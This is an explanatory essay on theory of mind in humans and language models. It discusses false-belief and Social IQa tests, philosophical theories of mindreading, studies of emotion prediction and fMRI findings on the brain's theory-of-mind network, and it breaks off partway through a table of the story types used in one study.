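# Social and emotional understanding in people and language models: the evidence from theory-of-mind tests

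## The claim of a gap and the tests behind it

Theory of mind, also called mentalising, is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to use these to predict what they will do. People rely on it when they guess why a friend has gone quiet or judge how much of a story a listener already knows. Psychologists have tested it in children for more than forty years, mostly with short stories followed by a question. Because these stories are easy to put into text, researchers can also give them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compare the models' scores with people's. Many have concluded that the models do not match people.

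### Theory of mind and its parts

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it "imputes mental states" to itself and to others. These states include purpose, knowledge, belief, doubt, pretending and liking. They called this a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and because inferring them can help predict what another creature will do. An individual can have such a theory without being able to state it. Other names include "mindreading", "folk psychology" and "social understanding", each with a slightly different focus, according to *At the heart of human communication*, an article on theory of mind and language use. Unlike Premack and Woodruff's definition, the standard tests cover only the mental states of others, which matters when the argument turns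 to introspection, finding out about one's own mental states from the inside.

Many psychologists divide theory of mind into a cognitive part, inferring what someone believes or intends, and an affective part, inferring what someone feels. In a test used by Jarvis, Keage and colleagues (2023) in *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, participants watch actors play out a scene between Ruth and Gary. Whether Ruth thinks Gary ought to stop and help her is a cognitive question, and whether she is annoyed with him is an affective one. Some researchers still treat the two as a single ability. The usual evidence for separating them is that certain groups of patients do badly on one kind of question and not on the other, but Jarvis and colleagues point out that a single ability can also produce that pattern. They still favour more than one ability. If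 they are right, a good score on questions about beliefs is weak evidence of skill with feelings, in a person or in a model.

### The Sally-Anne story

The best-known test of the cognitive part is the false-belief task, in which the right answer depends on a character's mistaken belief and not on the facts. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it in 1983. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used the same puppet-play method with autistic children, children with Down's syndrome, and other children. In the version that became standard, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The question is where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

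She will look in the basket. Leslie (2000) explains that predicting this requires taking into account both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. Without the desire she would have no reason to look for it, and if her belief were correct she would go to the box. But she did not see Anne move the marble and nobody told her, so she still believes it is in the basket. The child knows the marble is in the box and has to leave that knowledge out of the prediction. Sally's belief has to be false because otherwise a child could pass by saying where the marble is, without thinking about Sally.

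A single false-belief story is still easy to pass for a bad reason. "Basket" is also the answer of someone who always names the first container in the story. The true-belief control guards against this. It is the same story with one change, that Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble, so that belief and fact agree and the right answer becomes the box. Set side by side, the two stories separate several ways of answering:

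| Rule for answering | Sally is away during the move | Sally watches the move |
|---|---|---|
| Name the place where the marble is now | box (wrong) | box (right) |
| Name the place where the marble was first | basket (right) | basket (wrong) |
| Name the place where Sally last saw the marble | basket (right) | box (right) |

Only someone who keeps track of Sally can consistently pass both. But the last rule depends on what she saw, not what she believes, so it is debatable whether a solver who follows it has attributed a belief to her or has learned a reliable habit about people and objects. Adding more stories of the same kind will not settle that. A solver can also pass by luck, since with two containers a guesser gets one story right half the time and both right a quarter of the time.

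Researchers who test models usually need hundreds of such stories, and a program can write them. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) used a collection called ToMi, whose generator picks characters, an object and some containers, and adds irrelevant sentences, such as one saying that somebody likes the potato. It also adds factual questions about where the object really is and where it was at the beginning. A solver who gets these wrong has lost track of the story, so that solver's mistakes about Sally are not evidence about theory of mind. Sap and colleagues hold that the true-belief questions require theory of mind just as the false-belief ones do. The first row of the table is a reason to doubt this, since someone who always reports the object's present location will answer every true-belief question correctly. The true-belief control is therefore informative when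 paired with a false-belief question.

A second-order question asks what one character thinks another character thinks. In one ToMi story, Ella and Oliver are in the laundry, where the slippers are in a box. Ella leaves, and Oliver moves the slippers to a basket. Where does Ella think Oliver will look for them? The answer is the box, because Ella missed the move and so supposes that the slippers are still there and that Oliver thinks so too.

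The item has a weakness, though, because Ella's own belief about the slippers is also "the box". A solver who ignores the words "Oliver will look" and answers a first-order question about Ella still gets it right. In a stricter item, a character's own belief must differ from the belief she attributes to someone else. Suppose Sally peeps through the keyhole and sees Anne move the marble, without Anne noticing her. Both now know that the marble is in the box, yet Anne expects Sally to look in the basket. Mental states can be nested further. Premack and Woodruff give the example "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win", but remark that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

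### A question about a feeling

The Sally-Anne story involves little emotion. Questions about feelings often come from Social IQa, a set of 37,588 multiple-choice items about everyday situations. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the set to measure social and emotional intelligence in computer models. Each item has a situation of a sentence or two, a question and three possible answers. Only one answer is correct, so random guessing gets about a third of the items right. In one item, Sydney has so much pent-up emotion that they burst into tears at work, and the question is how Sydney would feel afterwards. The choices are "affected", "like they released their tension" and "worse". The correct answer is the second, according to *Focus on Your Question!* (2024) and *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025), which both reuse the item as a worked example.

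What a score means depends partly on how the wrong answers were written. Sap and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to write the situations, questions and answers. People who set out to write a wrong answer tend to leave traces of this in the wording, and a model trained on thousands of items can learn to spot the traces without attending to the situation. So only half of the candidate wrong answers came from workers who were trying to be wrong. The other half were correct answers that workers gave to a different question about the same situation, so they sound like right answers. For example, after Alex spills food all over the floor, "get ready to eat" is a sensible answer to what Alex needed to do beforehand but a poor answer to what Alex will want to do next.

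Other workers then answered the finished items, and the researchers kept only those on which a majority agreed. The answer key is therefore a third-person reference answer, the majority opinion of onlookers. This is a limitation in Sydney's case. The worked solution in *Focus on Your Question!* starts from the premise that crying is often a way to release tension, which is true of people in general. But many people who had just cried in front of their colleagues would feel worse, and "affected" fits nearly anyone who has been in tears. Sydney is fictional and can't be asked. With a real person, researchers could use a first-person reference answer, the person's own report of the feeling, which might differ from the onlookers' answer.

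Social IQa also focuses less on emotion than its stated purpose suggests. About a fifth of its questions ask how somebody would feel. The largest group, 29%, asks what somebody will want to do next, and others ask for motives or a description of a character.

### Language models and the claim about them

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. It takes in text as tokens (words or parts of words) and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the internet, adjusting the settings to improve its predictions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the stages that usually follow. Developers tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, then on human raters' judgements of which outputs they prefer. For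 a reasoning model, they add training that leads it to work through a problem in a long stretch of text before answering.

Researchers commonly give a language model a multiple-choice test in one of two ways. They either ask the question and read the reply, or compute the probability the model assigns to each listed answer and count the most probable as its choice. Sap and colleagues used the second method in 2022 and put up to 35 solved examples before each Social IQa question. The same model may score differently under another procedure.

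*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) states that large language models "still fall short of human abilities" at inferring the mental states and emotions of others, citing the 2022 paper by Sap and colleagues. It also states that human social and emotional intelligence requires "both introspection and predicting the feelings of others", citing Salovey and Mayer's *Emotional Intelligence* (1990). A third statement, that a network of brain regions supports the understanding of other people's intentions, actions and emotions, cites work by the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe. All three are background to the paper's own experiment, which compared a model's internal representations with brain recordings from people following stories.

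The first of these is a free paraphrase. The psychologists Salovey and Mayer defined emotional intelligence as the ability to monitor one's own and other people's feelings, to tell them apart, and to use what one learns in thinking and acting. They mention introspection when they discuss how people learn to put emotions into words, and prediction of other people's behaviour when they describe the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory. The closest they come to "requires" is a conjecture about how people develop. Drawing on theories of child development, they suggest that appraising one's own feelings and appraising other people's are so closely related that one may not exist without the other. Their concept also includes managing one's own and other people's emotions, which no three-choice question can measure.

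The claim about models is worded more broadly than the evidence supports. Sap and colleagues tested GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2020, on Social IQa and ToMi. When Zhou and colleagues wrote "still," they were referring to the models of that period, well before reasoning models.

### Three meanings of "fall short"

A reader would probably take that sentence to mean that people score higher than a model on the same questions. This kind of gap is the easiest to show and the quickest to go out of date, since it holds for particular models on a particular test. It also depends on the human baseline, the score of the people who took the same test. Hurried online workers and attentive volunteers can produce quite different baselines, and on a test like Social IQa, people's answers are compared with those of a majority of people much like themselves.

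A model may instead match people on the familiar version of a test but fall behind when someone rewords it. The Sally-Anne story appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model has very likely seen it in training and could answer "basket" from memory. Researchers call this problem contamination. To check for it, they change the names and containers but keep the logic, or they change a detail that alters the answer. For example, if the box is made of glass, Sally will see the marble as soon as she walks in. If a model's score dropped sharply after such changes, that would mean the original score overstated its ability. People have to take the reworded version too, because some rewordings make a story harder for everybody.

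The remaining possibility is that the scores are alike, and stay alike under rewording, while the process behind them differs. Premack and Woodruff already had this problem with their chimpanzee, Sarah. She watched films of a man struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of his reach, and picked the photograph that showed the solution. On the first set of films she was right in 21 of 24 trials. She might have attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the man, but she might also have completed a sequence of events she knew from her own life, or put herself in his place and chosen what she would have done. More correct choices on the same films could not separate the first explanation from the other two. Premack and Woodruff argued that a test could do so if the explanations predicted different results. If her choices depended on who the actor was, for instance, she could not simply be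 choosing what she herself would do.

The same question is harder to answer for models in one respect, because the candidate processes include some that no animal uses, and easier in another, because researchers can inspect a model's computations. Most of Zhou and colleagues' background bears on this question, since introspection and a dedicated brain network concern how people reach their answers, which a test score does not measure. A model could agree with the annotators about Sydney, and about every similar character in the collection, without having anything resembling a feeling of its own to consult, and nobody could tell from the score.

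## How people work out what others think and feel

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people consult their own feelings when they judge what someone else feels. According to simulation theory, we understand others by running our own mental processes as if we were in their place. According to theory-theory, we apply general knowledge of how minds work. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal set out the modern form of simulation theory in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, revised November 2026) surveys the arguments since then. Psychologists have also measured how well people predict each other's feelings and opinions, and the results give reason to doubt that human judgement should be treated as the gold standard.

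### Running one's own mind offline

To simulate Sydney, an onlooker might imagine being at work with weeks of feeling bottled up, and then bursting into tears. She notices how the imagined scene makes her feel, perhaps embarrassed and somewhat relieved, and concludes that Sydney feels the same, without needing a general rule about crying.

Simulation theorists say that people can predict others' decisions by running their own decision-making "offline", which means using imagined desires and beliefs without acting on the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Frank, who wants a coffee and believes he can buy one at Central Café, so he decides to go there. Someone who doesn't want coffee can imagine having the same desire and belief and feed them into her own decision-making mechanism. This produces a pretend decision to go to the café, from which she can predict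 that Frank will go.

Under the encyclopedia's definition, one mental state simulates another if it comes from re-using the type of mechanism that normally produces the other and resembles the other in some significant respect. The pretend decision qualifies because it resembles Frank's real decision and comes from the same kind of mechanism, which serves its main function in him and a secondary function in her.

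The definition of simulation requires re-use because the philosopher Susan Hurley objected that resemblance alone would count too much as simulation. If a person formed mental pictures by working through stored information about vision, as a computer program would, the pictures might closely resemble real seeing, but the process would be the one that theory-theorists describe. Heal objected that requiring re-use could exclude too much. If the brain had two decision mechanisms that followed identical principles, one for real desires and one for imagined ones, the definition would imply that nobody ever simulates a decision, which seems wrong. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft replied that one mechanism is more economical than two, and that people mix imagined premises with their real beliefs all the time, which would be odd if separate mechanisms handled them. These arguments rest on plausibility,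 and there is little direct evidence that imagined beliefs re-use the machinery of real ones.

The mistakes people make are better evidence for simulation theory. Someone simulating another person has to set aside her own knowledge and wishes, and if she doesn't do so completely, she will attribute to the other person what she herself would think or feel. People often make this kind of mistake, for example by assuming that others know what they know. Simulation theorists cite these egocentric errors in support of their view, though the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe has used the errors people make to argue against simulation.

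### Disgust and mirroring

Imagining Sydney's afternoon is voluntary and takes some effort. Simulation theorists also describe an automatic kind of simulation that seeing another person triggers. The idea goes back to recordings from single neurons in macaque monkeys. Some of these cells, which researchers named mirror neurons, fired both when the monkey grasped something and when it watched another agent do so.

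Disgust is the clearest emotional case. In 2003, Bruno Wicker and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched videos of disgusted faces and while they inhaled foul smells. The left anterior insula responded preferentially to both. On the re-use definition this looks like simulation, because a mechanism whose main function is to produce disgust is also active when a person only sees disgust in someone else.

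This overlap doesn't show whether mirrored disgust helps the viewer recognise the expression, because she might recognise it some other way first and then feel a little disgusted as a result. Critics make the same point about actions, where they suspect that mirroring follows understanding instead of producing it. Huntington's disease offers some evidence on disgust, because it damages the area's mirroring function. People with the disease have trouble both feeling disgust and attributing it to others, and Luca Barlassina argues from this that mirrored disgust plays a key part in recognising disgust in other people. But Huntington's also damages much else in the brain, so the two impairments might have separate causes.

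### Where introspection comes in

In the Sydney example, the onlooker has to notice her own feeling. Alvin Goldman, whose version of simulation theory is the most fully worked out, says she does this by introspection. In the encyclopedia's illustration, Lisa sees John make a disgusted face and feels faint disgust herself. She introspects this state, classifies it as disgust, and then judges that John is disgusted. Goldman counts only the judgement as mindreading proper, and regards the simulation and introspection as its causes.

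Gordon thinks that people can simulate others without introspection. He draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans's observation that a person who wants to know whether she believes something usually asks whether it is true. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window. Gordon calls this the ascent routine and thinks people also use it when they simulate someone else. Someone imagining herself as Sally, who left the room before Anne moved the marble, asks where the marble is. From Sally's point of view it is in the basket, so she concludes that Sally believes it is there.

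This routine works well for the Sally-Anne story but badly for Sydney. Peter Carruthers has objected that it is hard to see how it could extend from beliefs to goals, decisions or fears. An imagined Sydney could not learn from any fact about the office whether the tears had brought relief. To explain how we attribute feelings, a simulation theorist therefore seems to need something like Goldman's introspective step. Zhou and colleagues' statement that social and emotional intelligence requires introspection fits Goldman's theory much better than Gordon's.

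### General knowledge about minds

Theory-theorists attribute the same abilities to a body of mostly tacit knowledge. It might include the rule that, other things being equal, someone who wants an outcome and believes a certain action will bring it about will decide to take that action. Anyone who knows this rule, and knows that a friend wants strawberries and thinks there are some in the kitchen, can infer that the friend will go there. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare the two theories to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory or build a model of the plane and test it. In simulation theory, people use their own minds as the model. The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can state the laws of aerodynamics, while most people cannot state the rules they use to predict what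 their friends will do.

Simulation theorists reply that a person who can already make decisions doesn't need to store rules describing how decisions are made. Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is really just theory. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends entirely on what he knows about physics, and he thought pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be no different. Goldman and Heal answered that two people, unlike a person and a bridge, are similar enough for one to stand in for the other.

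That answer works only as far as the two people are similar. Most people will find it hard to simulate a desire they regard as irrational or vile, yet they can often predict what someone with that desire will do, so they must be drawing on general information about such people. Many theorists have adopted hybrid accounts, which combine simulation and theory. Heal, for instance, holds that people simulate rational thought but use theory for the states and connections they cannot make sense of from the inside. Hybrid accounts fit the evidence well, but critics object that almost any result will be compatible with them unless they specify when people simulate and when they theorise.

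### Reading oneself

Some theory-theorists also doubt that people know their own minds by introspection. In 1993 the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argued this from experiments in which a child opens a sweet box and finds pencils inside. Three-year-olds tend to say that another child, who has not looked inside, will think the box contains pencils. Many also say that they themselves thought it contained pencils before they opened it. If children could observe their own beliefs directly, one would expect them to do better on the question about themselves. Gopnik concluded that we come to know our own beliefs through the same theory we apply to other people, and that long practice gives us the illusion of seeing them directly. But the experiments concern a belief the child has just given up, so people may still have direct access to their present beliefs and, even more plausibly, to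 their feelings.

Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) and earlier papers. He argues that if Goldman is right, introspection should develop before the ability to read others' minds, and some people should have intact introspection but be unable to read others' minds. He argues that the data support neither prediction. On his view, people interpret their own minds with the same faculty they use to interpret others, but with richer evidence, including inner speech and bodily sensations.

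If Gopnik and Carruthers are right, good mindreaders do not rely on a power of introspection that poor mindreaders lack. People would also be interpreting when they report their own feelings, though with much more information than an onlooker has.

Four-year-olds usually pass the Sally-Anne test and three-year-olds usually fail it, which long suggested that children acquire the idea of a false belief at about four. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested 15-month-old babies without using words. The babies watched an actor hide a toy in one of two boxes, and the toy then moved to the other box, sometimes without the actor noticing. Infants look longer at what they do not expect, and these babies looked longer when the actor reached into the box that did not match her belief about where the toy was, even when that belief was false. Researchers still dispute whether such findings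 replicate and whether they show a grasp of belief or of something simpler. If the findings hold up, children have some understanding of other minds before they can follow a story.

### Scripts, norms and stereotypes

Advocates of pluralistic folk psychology doubt the assumption, shared by both theories, that understanding people consists mainly of working out their mental states. A diner can expect the waiter to bring a menu without considering what the waiter believes or wants, because she knows how restaurants work. Kristin Andrews argues that people mostly rely on social scripts and stereotypes, and turn to mental states when something unusual happens. Tad Zawidzki gives mindreading an even smaller role. He thinks folk psychology mainly shapes people to be predictable, through norms and shared expectations, so that there is less to work out.

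Other pluralists keep mindreading central and treat other methods as inputs to it. In Evan Westra's model, an observer's view of someone's character or social group narrows down the beliefs and desires she will consider attributing to them. The encyclopedia entry concedes that simulation theory has no developed account of how stereotypes and norms enter a simulation.

The pluralist view matters for test questions. In the earlier example, Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the question is "What will Alex want to do next?" The question is about a desire, but anyone who knows what people usually do after a spill can answer it without thinking about Alex's mind, and people who answer correctly may be doing this.

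### Predicting the next feeling

Feelings follow one another in patterns that an observer could learn. In 2017 the psychologists Mark Thornton and Diana Tamir compared the patterns people expect with records of real ones. The records came largely from experience sampling, in which volunteers report how they feel whenever a phone or app prompts them during the day. In *Intuition for other people's emotional dynamics*, Thornton explains how to use such data to calculate the rate at which people who report one state, such as excitement, next report each of the others. If happiness came next after 120 of 300 reports of excitement, the rate from excited to happy would be 0.4.

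The researchers then told workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk that a person was feeling one state and asked how likely that person was to feel another next, for every possible pair. The ratings correlated with the real rates consistently across five data sets, the largest of which held two million emotion reports from a website called the Experience Project. The ratings closely followed how similar the two states were, but similarity did not fully explain their accuracy, so the workers also seem to have known something about the order in which states occur.

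Unlike answers on Social IQa, these ratings are scored against people's reports of their own emotions, averaged. A rater who knows what usually follows excitement can therefore get full credit and still be wrong about a particular excited person. Thornton acknowledges this limit of the design, in which raters learned nothing about who the person was or what was happening to them. In *How far in the future can we predict others' affective states?*, Cappello, Lettieri and colleagues (2021) asked 62 people to rate changes among 37 emotions over five intervals, from 15 minutes to four days. The ratings became less certain as the interval grew.

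People may use their own emotional lives to predict how other people's emotions change, as simulation theory suggests. Ma de Sousa, Schwyck and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness is associated with unstable and distorted emotion transition predictions*, pooled studies in which people rated changes from one emotion to another, both for themselves and for a typical other person. The researchers judged accuracy against the group's average self-rating. Lonelier participants predicted others less accurately, and their ratings of themselves were further from the average. They relied on their own patterns less than other participants did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were projecting an unusual inner life onto everyone else. They also expected other people to swing more often between good and bad moods. Lonely people may be neglecting a useful guide by not drawing on their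 own experience, or they may know that they are unusual and have nothing better to rely on. The findings are correlational and cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also cannot show whether people simulate others' emotions or apply a general theory of emotion, since ratings of oneself and of others would agree in either case.

People may also learn about mental states by watching others. In *Transition dynamics shape mental state concepts*, Thornton, Rmus and colleagues (2023) showed people sequences of invented mental states, which nobody could have experienced. The more often one state followed another, the more alike people judged the two to be, so they had formed ideas about the states from their order alone. People may learn about actions in a similar way. In *People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions*, Thornton and Tamir (2021) ran five preregistered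 studies and found that people also know which actions tend to follow which. Thornton and Tamir worked out the real rates from sources that included film scripts and WikiHow instructions.

### From a choice to a feeling

Observers also predict feelings from events. Many psychologists think that a person's emotions arise from appraisal, an evaluation of an event against that person's goals and expectations. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, propose that observers make this evaluation on the other person's behalf, a process they call "third-person appraisal". If Bob hears that Sally has had a glowing performance review and knows that she wants a promotion, he will expect her to be pleased. If he also knows that she was not expecting the review, he will expect her to be surprised. In their gambling experiments, people's predictions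 of a player's feelings depended on the amount won and on how it compared with what the player could have expected to win.

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) implements this idea as a computer program for one situation, the final round of the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two players talk, then secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would always steal. Real players split about half the time, so they must care about something else, and an observer can use their choices to infer what it is.

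The program starts with a model of how a player decides. Leaving out reputation, the expected value of a choice is

EU(choice) = Σ P(other's choice) × [M · v(money − hoped-for money) − A · v(lead) − D · v(deficit)]

The sum runs over the two things the other player might do, and P is how likely the player thinks each of them is. M is the weight the player puts on money, A is how much the player dislikes ending up ahead of the other, and D is how much the player dislikes ending up behind. The function v is a form of logarithm, so each additional thousand dollars adds less value. The player is more likely to make the choice that scores higher on this formula, but does not always do so. In the televised game, players also care what the audience will think of them, so the full program includes weights for wanting to seem ungreedy, fair, or hard to exploit.

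The observer sees only the choice and has to reason back to the mind behind it. Houlihan and colleagues call this inverse planning, and they do it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(mental state | action) = P(action | mental state) × P(mental state) / P(action)

In an example with invented numbers, an observer thinks Arthur is equally likely to expect Bella to split or to steal. She also thinks he would split 70% of the time if he expected Bella to split and 20% of the time if he expected Bella to steal. Then Arthur splits. The probability that he trusted Bella and split is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the probability that he distrusted her and split is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The total probability that he splits is 0.45, so the observer should now be 0.35 / 0.45, or about 78%, confident that he trusted Bella. If he had stolen, the same calculation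 would give 0.15 / 0.55, or about 27% confidence that he trusted her.

The observer then learns that Bella stole, and predicts how surprised Arthur will be. If she rates a trusting player's surprise at 9 out of 10 and a distrustful player's at 2, she predicts 0.78 × 9 + 0.22 × 2, or about 7.4. If Arthur had stolen too, she would predict about 3.9. The predictions differ because Arthur's own choice changes what the observer thinks he believed, even though Bella steals and he leaves with nothing in both cases.

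The program does this for all the weights together and then computes four kinds of appraisal: how much the player valued the outcome, how much it differed from what he expected, how things would have gone if he had chosen differently, and how they would have gone if the other player had. It uses these appraisals to predict the strength of 20 emotions, from joy and relief to envy and contempt. The researchers fitted the definitions of these emotions statistically to the predictions of 554 people who had seen a player's photograph, the size of the pot and both choices. The fitted definitions are readable; gratitude, for example, increases when the other player could have taken everything and chose not to.

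Houlihan and colleagues tested the program against another 1,512 observers, who also learned something about each player, such as their job. Its agreement with them was 0.854, where 1 is perfect. Without the step that infers a player's mind from the choice, agreement fell to 0.762. When the program considered only money, it was 0.663, and the program could no longer account for envy, guilt, gratitude or respect. Observers evidently think about why players chose as they did and whether those players care about fairness. Observers expected about as much joy from someone who split and took half the pot as from someone who stole all of it.

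Nobody asked the players how they felt, so 0.854 measures agreement between a program and onlookers. Houlihan and colleagues say they wanted to model people's intuitive theory of emotion, not to find out whether the theory is true. Ong and colleagues name two ways onlookers can go wrong. They may appraise the event on dimensions that do not matter to the person, for instance when the onlooker and the person come from different cultures, or they may be wrong about what the person wanted or expected.

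### How often people get it wrong

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reported 25 experiments on whether taking another person's perspective helps people judge more accurately what that person thinks or feels. When the researchers described some of the tests to 336 people, 68% predicted that those who took the other person's perspective would do better.

The first fifteen experiments used standard tests with strangers. Participants named the emotion in a photographed face or posture, picked the word that fitted a pair of eyes, distinguished real smiles from fake ones, or judged whether somebody on video was lying. Some were told to imagine being the person they saw, and others got no special instructions. Those told to do this reported trying harder to take the other's point of view, but they were less accurate by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Few of the experiments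 showed this difference reliably on their own. Some of the extra instructions bear on simulation theory more directly. In one experiment, telling people to consult their own feelings lowered their scores. In others, copying the facial expression before naming it, or mimicking the face while looking at it, did not help.

Nine further experiments mostly asked people to predict the tastes and opinions of romantic partners or strangers, whose own answers served as the correct ones. Imagining themselves as the other person again did not make people more accurate. It can even make them less accurate when the two people are alike. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which married people would have predicted their spouses' answers better by assuming that their spouses agreed with them.

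In the last experiment, one partner in each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked, some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and some first spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Correlation with the partner's answers |
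|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 0.50 |
| Imagined a day as the partner | 3.95 | 0.39 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 0.81 |

Someone marking the scale at random would get about three exactly right. Predictors who asked about half the statements improved only on those. Across all groups, predictors thought they had got nearly 14 right but got about six, and those who had asked were hardly more confident than the others.

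These experiments probably don't refute simulation theory. People may simulate without being told to, in which case the instruction adds effort but no information. Simulation theorists have also always said that simulation is limited by how similar the two minds are and by what the simulator knows about the other person. The experiments do count against the idea that imagining harder gives access to another mind, which accounts for a good part of simulation theory's everyday appeal.

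People look competent on tests such as Social IQa, where the answer key is what other people would say. When the key is what a particular person thinks, even long-standing partners do modestly. Feelings are no easier to judge. Houlihan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a statistical program received human ratings of some 6,000 real-life events on 25 dimensions of appraisal. Even with these ratings, it picked the emotion the person had reported, from 14 options, only 51% of the time, compared with the 7% expected from guessing. Facial expressions help less than they seem to, since intense joy and intense distress can look much alike, as Ong and colleagues note. A language model could therefore match or even beat the human baseline and still often misread people.

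### What a learner could get from text

Scripts and norms are the easiest to find in text. People write them down in novels, advice columns and rulebooks, and Thornton and Tamir took their action patterns from film scripts and WikiHow, which are already text. Text also contains patterns of emotion, given enough first-person reports like those of the Experience Project. The participants who learned about invented mental states had never felt them, but still formed concepts of them only from the order in which the states occurred, though they could draw on a lifetime of other feelings.

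The rules that theory-theorists describe also look learnable from text. Writers rarely state these rules but follow them in every story where a character acts on a mistaken belief. Houlihan and colleagues' program feels nothing, yet it reproduces people's predictions of envy and guilt quite well. It had two large advantages, though, because its designers built in the distinction between beliefs and preferences and it only had to handle one game. Tests are needed to show whether a language model can learn that distinction from text alone.

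Simulating a decision, such as whether to go to a café for a coffee, takes a mechanism that turns beliefs and desires into choices, and the theory doesn't require a system with that mechanism to have feelings. But on the re-use definition, only a system that can feel disgust can simulate it. A model that had read every account of nausea and always predicted correctly when people would feel it would, like Hurley's imagined visualiser, be producing the right output from stored information.

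A language model that learns about feelings from text rather than experience would not necessarily misjudge them more often than people do. Evidence from people with Huntington's disease suggests that people may depend on their own disgust to recognise it in others, but this doesn't rule out other ways of recognising it. Personal experience might matter most where there are few written descriptions to learn from, as with feelings people seldom put into words or the look on someone's face just before they compose it. In those cases, an observer who has had the feeling may have an advantage.

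Asking someone what they think or feel works if they answer honestly and the asker makes sensible use of the answer. The asker doesn't need to share the feeling or have a good theory of emotion. Asking was also the only method that reliably made Eyal and colleagues' participants more accurate.

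## Brain networks for social understanding

About two decades of brain imaging support Zhou and colleagues' statement that a network of brain regions underlies the understanding of other people. The imaging shows which regions respond when people try to understand others, though not how well they do it. It can therefore show whether understanding minds is separate from other abilities, such as understanding sentences. In adults these two abilities are largely separate, so some researchers suspect that a system trained only on language will lack something that people have.

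Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Scanning someone who is reading a story reveals little by itself, because reading involves vision, language, memory and attention. Researchers therefore scan people during two tasks and look for regions that respond more to one than to the other. Their conclusions depend on how well they matched the two tasks.

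### Emily's Porsche and the apple

Around 2000, laboratories in London and then in other countries began scanning people who were thinking about other people's thoughts. Saxe (2024) recounts that they all found much the same regions, despite using different tasks and scanners. The most prominent is the temporoparietal junction, the area above and behind each ear where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The others are the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes; the precuneus, further back on the inner surface; and parts of the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the temporal lobe. Researchers call these regions the theory-of-mind network.

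An imaging study of theory of mind needs a control story that doesn't involve beliefs. Early studies compared false-belief stories with stories in which a character acts on a true belief. The temporoparietal junction responded strongly to both, and some researchers concluded that it had no special role in theory of mind. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, replied that this doesn't follow. A reader who follows Sally as she watches Anne move the marble is still thinking about what Sally believes, so a region used for this kind of thinking should respond to both stories. A true-belief control does work well for scoring answers, because it catches people who always name the first container.

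In their first experiment, 25 people read short stories without being told to think about minds. In one, a boy spends hours ripping newspaper into strips for an art project and goes out to buy flour. His mother comes home and throws the strips away. The reader has to infer that she took them for rubbish. In a control story, someone leaves a pot of water on low heat overnight and in the morning the water is gone, so the reader has to infer a physical cause instead. People spent about the same time on both kinds of story, 6.4 and 6.5 seconds. In 22 of the 25, part of the temporoparietal junction responded more to the stories about minds.

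These stories still differed in two other ways. Only the belief stories were about people, and only they involved a representation that doesn't match the facts. Developmental psychologists had already solved the second problem with the false-photograph story. In Saxe and Kanwisher's version, someone photographs an apple hanging on a branch, and the wind blows the apple to the ground while the film develops. The reader must then say where the apple is in the photograph. In the matching false-belief story, John tells Emily that he owns a Porsche, but his car is really a Ford. Emily knows nothing about cars and believes him, so when she sees the car she thinks it is a Porsche. Both stories require the reader to set aside the current facts and answer from a representation that doesn't match them, but only in Emily's story is that representation in someone's mind.

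The second experiment added three kinds of story to separate thinking about minds from thinking about people:

| Story | Includes a person | Includes a mental state | Includes a mismatch with the facts | Response in the temporoparietal junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily thinks the Ford is a Porsche | yes | yes | yes | stronger |
| The photograph shows the apple on the branch | no | no | yes | weaker |
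| Susie's parents want a picnic in the park | yes | yes | no | stronger |
| Emily was always the tallest in her class | yes | no | no | weaker |
| The solar system has nine planets | no | no | no | weaker |

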